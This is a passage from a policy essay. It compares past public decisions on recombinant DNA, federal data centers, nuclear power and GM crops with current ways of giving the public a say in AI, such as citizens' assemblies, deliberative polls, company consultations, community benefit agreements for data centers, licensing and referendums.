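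David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge's rules had forbidden work that the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. But the rules didn't keep the biotechnology industry away. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives favored Cambridge partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighboring towns might still impose any kind of restriction. When the city accidentally repealed its ordinance, Biogen pointed out the mistake and helped revise the ordinance. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents attended a meeting about the laboratory, the city considered a ban, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge.

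About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) summarizes Scheffler's explanation that clear local rules reassured the banks and property developers who paid for laboratories. This is plausible, but Biogen's scientists also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew quickly in California under looser rules. Strict rules didn't drive the industry away, but this history doesn't establish that they attracted it.

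The decision looks good today. Nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research, so the moratorium probably prevented no harm, but a six-month delay was reasonable when scientists themselves disagreed about the danger. However, George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early experiments, told The Harvard Crimson that people worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored the possibility that somebody might use the technique to make a weapon.

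### The National Data Center, 1965 to 1968

In 1965 a committee of economists proposed a National Data Center, a central archive of federal statistics. The government's data was spread across twenty agencies, stored on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often couldn't find out what existed. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) describes how the plan failed.

Opponents feared that the proposed federal data archive would grow into a file on every American. Congress held hearings in 1966, newspapers warned of Big Brother, and citizens wrote to the president. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who led the House inquiry, accepted that the planners meant no harm but asked what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". The planners had no good answer because they had hardly considered privacy. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who had written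 one of the main reports, admitted that this was "a gigantic oversight".

The government later offered to include only samples of the population and to add legal protections, but by then few people trusted the plan. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until somebody had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 the administration had stopped working on it. The law professor Arthur Miller, one of its leading critics, thought the center had become a lightning rod for vague discontent about computers. Supporters of the proxy reading think data centers attract discontent about AI in much the same way.

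The controversy contributed to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies use and share records about individuals. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) also traces the law to the government's enemies lists and its spying on activists in the McCarthy and Watergate eras.

The law still has practical effects. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken it by combining Social Security and immigration records into a searchable citizenship database, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. Some states had used the database to remove people from their voter rolls, including citizens whom it wrongly listed as noncitizens. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling before the midterm elections, according to EPIC's *Appeals Court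 Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*. This is close to what Gallagher feared, so it would be wrong to dismiss the opposition of the 1960s as a panic.

But opponents stopped only the government's archive. Miller himself called the victory largely "a Pyrrhic one", because private companies went on collecting personal data. *How “Archive” Became a Verb*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the center's failure gave these companies room to expand, and *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) similarly describes private systems filling a vacuum. But an archive for researchers seems unlikely to have stopped credit bureaus and advertisers, which had their own reasons to collect data. The more convincing criticism is that Congress examined the government's plan closely and paid little attention to the companies.

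### Nuclear power in Austria and Sweden

On November 5, 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on a nuclear power plant it had finished building at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Opponents worried about accidents, earthquakes and radioactive waste. They won with 50.5% of the vote, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

Some of those votes probably had little to do with nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they supported the plant. The margin was so narrow that a small number of such votes could have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and won an absolute majority the following year.

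Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks of the vote and added the ban to the constitution in 1999. The plant never ran, and its owners built a power station a few kilometers away, at Dürnrohr, that burned coal until 2019.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power, so voters could not choose to keep it permanently. The first two would let the country finish and use 12 reactors, then phase them out as the economy allowed. The main difference between them was that the second also called for public ownership. The third would close the six operating reactors within ten years. The options received 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% of the vote.

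Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. Sweden still completed the other six, which doubled the number of working reactors after the vote to phase them out. Governments closed only the two at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005, and owners later shut four others, mainly because the reactors were losing money. In 2010, parliament voted by a margin of two to allow new reactors to replace old ones, and in 2023 it removed the limit on their number.

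Replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels causes deaths because burning coal pollutes the air. Staffan Qvist and Barry Brook estimated in *Environmental and Health Impacts of a Policy to Phase Out Nuclear Power in Sweden* (2015) that closing Barsebäck had caused about 2,400 deaths and 95 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by October 2014. These figures assume that fossil-fuel plants, many of them abroad, made up for the lost electricity. If wind or hydropower replaced some of it, the true figures were lower.

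The Zwentendorf nuclear plant, with a capacity of about 700 megawatts, would have produced 4.9 terawatt-hours a year if it ran 80% of the time. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson's *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) puts deaths from European coal power at about 25 per terawatt-hour, and from nuclear power at less than 0.1. If coal had replaced all of Zwentendorf's electricity, it would have killed about 120 people and released more than 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide each year. The real figures are probably lower, since Austria gets most of its electricity from rivers and Dürnrohr had better filters than most coal plants of its time.

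In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power worldwide had prevented about 1.8 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of emissions between 1971 and 2009, and had caused about 4,900 deaths. Counts of deaths leave out other harms, such as the towns that people had to abandon around Chernobyl. Even so, on the evidence about health and climate, the Austrian decision looks like a mistake. Most Austrians don't regard it as one, and no major party wants to reverse it.

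### Genetically modified crops and "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Many people feared for their health and for wildlife, and distrusted the companies that sold the seeds. They also remembered that ministers had called British beef safe before scientists linked it to a fatal brain disease in 1996.

The government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran for six weeks that summer on a budget of about £500,000. People held an estimated 675 meetings, and about 37,000 filled in a questionnaire. Of these respondents, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food.

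Anyone could take part in the debate on GM food, so it attracted people who already had strong views. Nick Pidgeon, Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared it with a representative survey of 1,363 people in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (2005). About 36% of respondents opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and around 40% were neither for nor against. The debate therefore made public feeling look much stronger than it was, although it correctly showed that opponents outnumbered supporters.

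The organizers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who weren't activists. These participants met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject, and then met again. They came to see more possible benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but they also became more worried about the risks. This suggests that deliberation may not make the public more favorable to AI.

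The government replied in March 2004 that it saw no scientific case for a general ban and would judge each crop separately. It approved one type of GM maize, with conditions, and rejected GM beet and oilseed rape because official field trials had found fewer weeds and insects in fields of those crops. Bayer dropped its maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

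Later evidence doesn't support the fears about health. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. The environmental record is more mixed, because heavy use of the weedkillers that some GM crops tolerate has produced resistant weeds. Safety studies can't refute the objection that companies would benefit more than the public, because it was never a scientific claim. In 2023 Parliament loosened England's rules for gene-edited plants whose changes could have arisen through traditional breeding.

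### Why some decisions worked better than others

The procedures differed in what participants could choose and in the legal force of the result.

| Procedure | What participants could choose | Legal force | Result today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge review board | Approval, a ban or any conditions | Advice, which the council made law | Local rules and inspections continue |
| Hearings on the National Data Center | Support, changes or delay | Advice from Congress to the administration | No center, but a privacy law |
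| Austrian referendum | Open the plant or not | Binding | The ban continues |
| Swedish referendum | Three ways to phase out nuclear power | Advisory | Parliament has abandoned the phase-out |
| "GM Nation?" | Any opinion | None | No commercial GM crops |

Cambridge's board could attach conditions, which let it take the danger seriously without stopping the research. Austrian voters could only accept or reject the Zwentendorf plant as it stood, even if they wanted a stronger containment building or a better plan for the waste. Harvard also hadn't built its laboratory yet, while Austria had already spent billions of schillings on its plant, which made compromise harder and the result much more expensive.

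Cambridge also had a permanent committee that could adapt the rules. When companies wanted to grow bacteria in far larger volumes than universities did, the city revised its ordinance in 1981 without repeating the whole dispute. Sweden, by contrast, set the date for its nuclear phase-out 30 years ahead, although nobody could know how much electricity the country would need or how seriously people would take climate change. Different politicians later had to carry it out, and they changed their minds.

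The board's members had to listen to both sides before deciding, and residents could see that the board's work led to a law. "GM Nation?" gathered far more opinions, but the government had never said how much they would influence its decision.

These are only a few cases, and they differ in much more than procedure. A city can allow some experiments and forbid others, but there is no similar middle option when deciding whether to run a reactor. Cambridge was also lucky that recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. If an organism had escaped in 1978 and killed people, the same careful procedure would now be seen as a failure. A lasting ban isn't necessarily a failure of procedure, since Austria's nuclear ban has kept its public support for almost 50 years.

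People who believe that officials won't listen may turn to force. In the 1970s, Minnesota farmers fought at hearings and in court against a high-voltage power line across their land, then concluded that special interests controlled the commissions making the decisions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes how some of them then shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled transmission towers. He sees a similar risk with data centers, which serve the whole country while their neighbors bear many of the burdens.

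### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Cambridge took about eight months to get from its first hearing to its ordinance, and the science changed little in that time. AI is changing faster. If the abilities of leading AI models double every four months, as Chris McGuire says, they would quadruple in eight. Rules about particular models would soon be out of date, so a permanent body like Cambridge's committee is more useful for AI than a single vote. Zweifel-Keegan also points to the American railroads of the 19th century as a warning. Their owners built far ahead of demand and left behind bankruptcies and economic crises.

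Private companies also control AI more completely. Harvard and MIT depended on federal grants, so the NIH could set conditions, and the National Data Center needed the support of Congress. Frontier AI developers need much less from the government. Cambridge could regulate private biotechnology companies because they needed buildings and sewers in the city. AI companies need buildings too, but their models can run somewhere else.

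International competition limited these earlier decisions less than it limits decisions about AI, though it had some effect. Scheffler describes how Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, feared delays in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and did important gene-cloning experiments in Britain. But Austria could give up nuclear power without losing much to its neighbors, and it could still import electricity. A country that restricts AI may fall behind militarily or economically, and models that companies release abroad could still affect its people.

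Many of the people who object to AI also use it. Few residents of Cambridge had any use for recombinant DNA in 1976, and British shoppers could easily buy food without GM ingredients. By contrast, many heavy users of AI oppose data centers in their area. A total ban on AI would take away something that many of the ban's supporters use, so it would probably be harder to sustain than Austria's ban on nuclear power, which applied to a plant that had never run. They would have to give up less under rules that allow some uses and forbid others, as in Cambridge.

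## Procedures that would give the public a part in AI decisions

The review board in Cambridge mattered because a city council turned its advice into law. Since 2023, governments, universities and AI companies have tried several ways of involving the public in decisions about AI, but most produced advice that nobody had to follow. Procedures with legal force, such as contracts and local referendums, have dealt mainly with data centers.

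### Citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organizers choose them by lot, usually in two stages. They first invite thousands of randomly selected residents, then draw the members from those who volunteer, weighting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

Few people accept an invitation to join a citizens' assembly. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the federal statistics office supplied 7,000 addresses. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered a questionnaire, 177 of them were available for all four days, and 40 became members. People with higher education made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, while the share on the political right fell from 11% to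 7%. The weighted draw used to select members reduced the share with higher education to 38% but raised the share on the right only to 8%. It could not correct for the roughly 6,300 people who never replied, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

Chance also matters in a group this small. If half of a population holds some view, the share holding it in a perfectly random group of 40 can easily range from 35% to 65%. So a narrow vote in an assembly is weak evidence of what most of the public would decide after the same preparation, though a near-unanimous vote is much stronger evidence.

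Belgium held a panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the presidency's report, states that 16,200 invitations brought in 1,170 volunteers, about 7%. An assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had a similar rate in 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. The Belgian panel's 60 members met over three weekends and received €320 each, and childcare if they needed it. They wrote nine messages for politicians, including one that AI should help workers without replacing them.

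The Belgian members came to view AI much more favorably. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and their agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The drop in agreement about employment is odd, because the members warned of lost pay and rising unemployment in their text. The volunteers were also unusually open to AI from the start, when their agreement that it has many useful applications averaged 4.9 out of 5.

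The choice of experts may have contributed to the change. Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, who observed the panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the panel mainly built support for existing policy. The organizers took the further development of AI for granted, and the more than 40 experts included no trade unions or digital rights groups. When members criticized AI heavily in the early sessions, the organizers changed the lineup for the final weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. The before-and-after scores therefore can't show what people would conclude from a fairer selection of evidence. But the members' conclusions were more critical than Petit and Oleart suggest. The members wrote that AI monopolies give a few companies too much power and endanger democracy, and they suggested a tax on robots.

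The panel had little chance of changing policy. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met, and the organizers asked for broad "visions" instead of specific recommendations. A foreign ministry official promised only to pass the work on to politicians.

Snohomish County, Washington, asked its assembly a narrower question, which was how the county government should use AI. The county council, which has the power to decide this, made a firmer promise by agreeing in advance to respond to the proposals, though it remains free to reject them. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article from Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for citizen participation, reports that the organizers sent 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services to reach people without a permanent address. In spring 2026,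 29 residents met for about 40 hours. They recommended that AI alone should never decide on anyone's rights or benefits, and that the county should test new systems in pilot projects before using them widely. The council received their report in July.

Some proposals would make assemblies a regular part of AI policy. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that recommends a permanent one for the United Kingdom. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a committee of the Irish parliament has called for one on those subjects. Ireland has the most experience of following assemblies with binding votes. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban on abortion, as an assembly had recommended. But voters who haven't heard an assembly's evidence may not accept its recommendations.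 In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care that had grown out of another assembly, partly because the government had changed the wording.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change after they learn about a subject. Organizers survey a sample, give everyone the same briefing, let small groups discuss it and question experts, and repeat the survey. Participants don't have to agree on a text, so a quiet person's answers count as much as a forceful speaker's.

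Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll in October 2023 on how chatbots should behave. As Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should always reveal that they aren't human. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each country, including from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points.

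Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, which is doubtful. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panels, and only 9.4% of the people it first interviewed took part. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Weighting the sample by age and education can't correct for such a large difference.

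Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in another Stanford forum in November 2025, on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were not among the six. The forum had 503 participants from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, unless the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the forum as a form of public consultation and contains no commitment to adopt the results.

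A deliberative poll can be separate from the decision it concerns, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other matters. In October 2025, Stanford gathered 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to deliberate on the law's provisions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. That same month, Governor Jared Polis set up a working group to rewrite the law. The group met behind closed doors, with business and technology groups often opposed to civil rights and labor groups, and reached unanimous agreement, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

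In May 2026, weeks before the original law would have taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a much lighter one based mainly on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The working group included organizations that speak for workers and minorities, which a random sample doesn't guarantee. But unlike the people in the deliberative poll, its members had a direct route to the governor and the legislature.

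### Public input run by AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called democratic inputs to AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions and software that looks for statements that people on opposing sides can accept. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding. In January 2024, it reported that participants' views could change from day to day and that the teams had struggled to reach people with poor internet access. It then set up a small team to continue the work.

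*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from public input. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the researchers edited the most popular ones into a "constitution", a written list used in training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public's version was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic kept its own constitution for the models it sold, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of disabled people. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a longer one written by its staff.

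OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read at least five requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible responses to each. A model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

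The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public approves of OpenAI's rules. Participants never had to read the rules, and the model that applied them was trained on data about human preferences, so it might have predicted people's choices well even from a poor set of rules. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose the requests and, after an internal review, adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

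In all of these exercises, the company made the final decision, and the questions were about how a chatbot should respond to people, not whether to train a more powerful model or when to release it. The exercises still changed a few rules, so they meet the test proposed by IHRB, the human rights institute, that engagement should change outcomes. Companies could give them more weight without much difficulty by promising beforehand to either adopt any change that a large majority supports or publish their reasons for refusing, and by letting an outside body choose the questions.

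### Community benefit agreements

Developers usually sign community benefit agreements in return for approval or an end to opposition. Some of these contracts are with local governments. Others are private agreements with coalitions of residents, unions and environmental groups, as the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* explains. A local government can bargain with its power over zoning, while a private coalition depends on its ability to sue or organize opposition.

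Many developers prefer to offer gifts. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million toward a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, near a data center that residents are still trying to stop, according to *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026). In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer has proposed paying every household $10,000 if it can build a data center for Amazon, and some residents call this a bribe. The sum is close to the median payment that opponents and undecided people named in the University of Virginia survey, so the proposal may show whether people accept in practice what they told pollsters they would. Courts won't always enforce informal promises. Anti-bribery laws also make it hard for a local government to accept money explicitly in exchange for approval, so a binding agreement should tie its benefits to the harms a project may cause.

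The best-known agreement for data centers is in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the city signed one in late 2025 for two sites. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* lists its main terms:

- Each site can use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day. The previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000.
- Noise at nearby homes and parks can't exceed the existing background level.
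- The owners pay $10 million into an economic development fund and $10 million into a clean energy fund, in installments as they build.
- If the owners miss a payment, the city can draw the money from a letter of credit, a bank's guarantee to pay.
- If they break another promise and don't correct it within 30 to 60 days, the city can ask a court for an order, which may go as far as closing the data center.
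- Anyone who buys a site takes on all of these obligations.

The water limit is easy to enforce because anyone with access to the meter can check it. Other terms are vaguer. In Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026), Vincent Nolette points out that the owners can meet the clean electricity promise by buying credits, that the noise rule has no decibel limit, and that two sites could each obey it while together making the neighborhood louder. To enforce the terms, the city must also be willing to pay for a lawsuit against much richer companies. A local group said it received a version of the text only two days before the council voted, so even this agreement gave most residents little part in the bargaining.

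Lancaster gave the developer no city tax breaks, which makes its agreement unusual. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares it with nine others, most of which go by other names. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the company will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project, while the city's tax rebate will be worth an estimated $529 million, so the fund returns about 3 cents of every dollar the city gives up. In Pima County, Arizona, the payments are only projected, and the developer can decide whether to make them. Some agreements became public only after the federation filed records requests, according to its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*.

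An agreement can even reduce the public's power. In Frederick County, Maryland, the state's highest court blocked a referendum on a zone where the county allowed data centers. The county then negotiated an agreement under which the developer contributes more than $110 million and keeps noise below 55 decibels instead of the 70 that the zoning allows. In return, the county freezes its zoning rules during construction, and any later action that restricts the developer's ability to build counts as a breach of contract. If residents elect a new council, it can't tighten the rules without risking a claim for damages.

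A community that refuses a data center may still have a weak bargaining position. Saline Township voted against the data center, but the developer sued and the township settled for a few million dollars in benefits. A poor town with no other prospect of investment may not feel able to refuse.

### Laws, licenses and referendums

Of the procedures here, only legislation can cover every developer in a country, and legislators can use it to set up the others. For example, they could require a regulator to respond to an assembly's recommendations. The public takes part through elections, lobbying and hearings, which have all the weaknesses already visible in Congress.

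Licensing would move individual decisions to an agency. Nuclear power is the closest American model. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor, people whose interests the reactor may affect can ask for a hearing, submit evidence and challenge the company's experts. After one such hearing, in January 1984, a licensing board refused to let the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois operate because it doubted the quality of the construction work. The board allowed the plant to operate only after further inspections and hearings later that year.

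A license for AI models could work in a similar way, but Congress would have to create it, because the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its own provisions. Congress would also have to decide who can take part. People who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor generally qualify for a hearing, but an AI model has no comparable group of nearby residents. One solution is to pay an independent advocate to represent the public, as many states do when utilities ask to raise electricity prices. Speed would also be a problem. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited almost four years for their license, and an AI model would be long out of date by then.

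Referendums can set general rules as well as decide on single sites. Port Washington's vote on tax incentives, for example, applies to any future developer. In November 2020, 56% of California voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. The agency has since written rules on how businesses may use automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies can also use referendums to secure lasting rules in their favor. On the same day, California voters approved Proposition 22, which let Uber, Lyft and DoorDash continue to treat their drivers as independent contractors. The companies and their allies had spent about $200 million on the campaign, and the legislature needs a seven-eighths vote to amend most of the measure.

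### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Who takes part | Knowledge | Usual time | Who must act | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | A few dozen volunteers, drawn by lot | Days of evidence | Months | Usually nobody | Organizers choose the question and experts |
| Deliberative poll | Hundreds of volunteers | A weekend of evidence | Months | Usually nobody | Sponsors choose the question |
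| Company exercise | About 1,000 recruits | Little beyond the examples shown | Weeks or months | Nobody | The company controls every stage |
| Benefit agreement | Officials, sometimes local groups | Good on local effects | Months | The developer, by contract | Secrecy and unequal resources |
| License with hearings | An agency, the developer and admitted parties | Potentially the highest | Months or years | The developer, by law | Lobbying; groups that can afford lawyers |
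| Legislation | Elected representatives | Varies | Often years | Everyone the law covers | Lobbying and campaign money |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | Mostly from the campaigns | A year or more | Government and companies | Expensive campaigns |

Assemblies are the hardest for activists to dominate, because members must be invited. Open hearings are much easier to dominate, since anyone with enough time and motivation can attend. Industry has more influence where money or technical information matters, as in licensing and referendums. No procedure in the table is representative, well informed, fast and binding all at once, so a sensible system would combine several. An assembly could recommend how much risk is acceptable, a legislature could turn the recommendation into law, and an agency could apply the law to each model.

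### Which procedures suit which decisions

Local governments already have most of the powers they need to decide where data centers are built. Officials interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists advise others to decide whether, where and on what conditions they want data centers before a developer arrives. An ordinance is the best way to do this because it applies to every project and requires public comment. A benefit agreement can then add promises about a particular site. Both work poorly when officials have signed nondisclosure agreements, because residents don't know about the deal and so can't influence it.

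Schools are probably the best place for a citizens' assembly on AI. A school district could draw parents, teachers and older students by lot, show them the evidence on tutoring systems and ordinary chatbots, and require the elected school board to respond. The decision is local and easy to reverse, and the participants know a lot about how children do their homework. But a company can change its product in the middle of the school year, so the district's contract would need to require notice of major changes and allow the district to suspend the product.

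An assembly would be a poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous model. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, a public hearing on the details might have helped attackers find the same security flaws. Three months of deliberation would also have been too slow if a rival was about to release something similar. The public can have more influence on rules set in advance, such as how confident developers must be that their safeguards work. An agency with its own testers could then decide quickly and partly in secret, and publish its reasons once the danger had passed. Elected legislators with security clearances could check its work in the meantime. People would still have to trust officials they can't observe, and a license that applies only at release wouldn't cover months of internal use before then.

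The pace of frontier development is the hardest case because no country controls it alone. Congress could limit the size or speed of American training runs, and an assembly could advise it on how much delay is worth accepting for more safety. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly that would agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, while national and local assemblies worked out specific policies. In 2021, a global assembly on climate change brought together about 100 people, drawn by lot from around the world, to deliberate online. It presented a declaration at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had to act on it. The United States would have about four members in an assembly of that size, so the countries that lead in AI would have little reason to accept its decisions as binding. An international limit on the pace of AI would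 need a treaty with inspections, and most people could influence it only through the governments that negotiate it.
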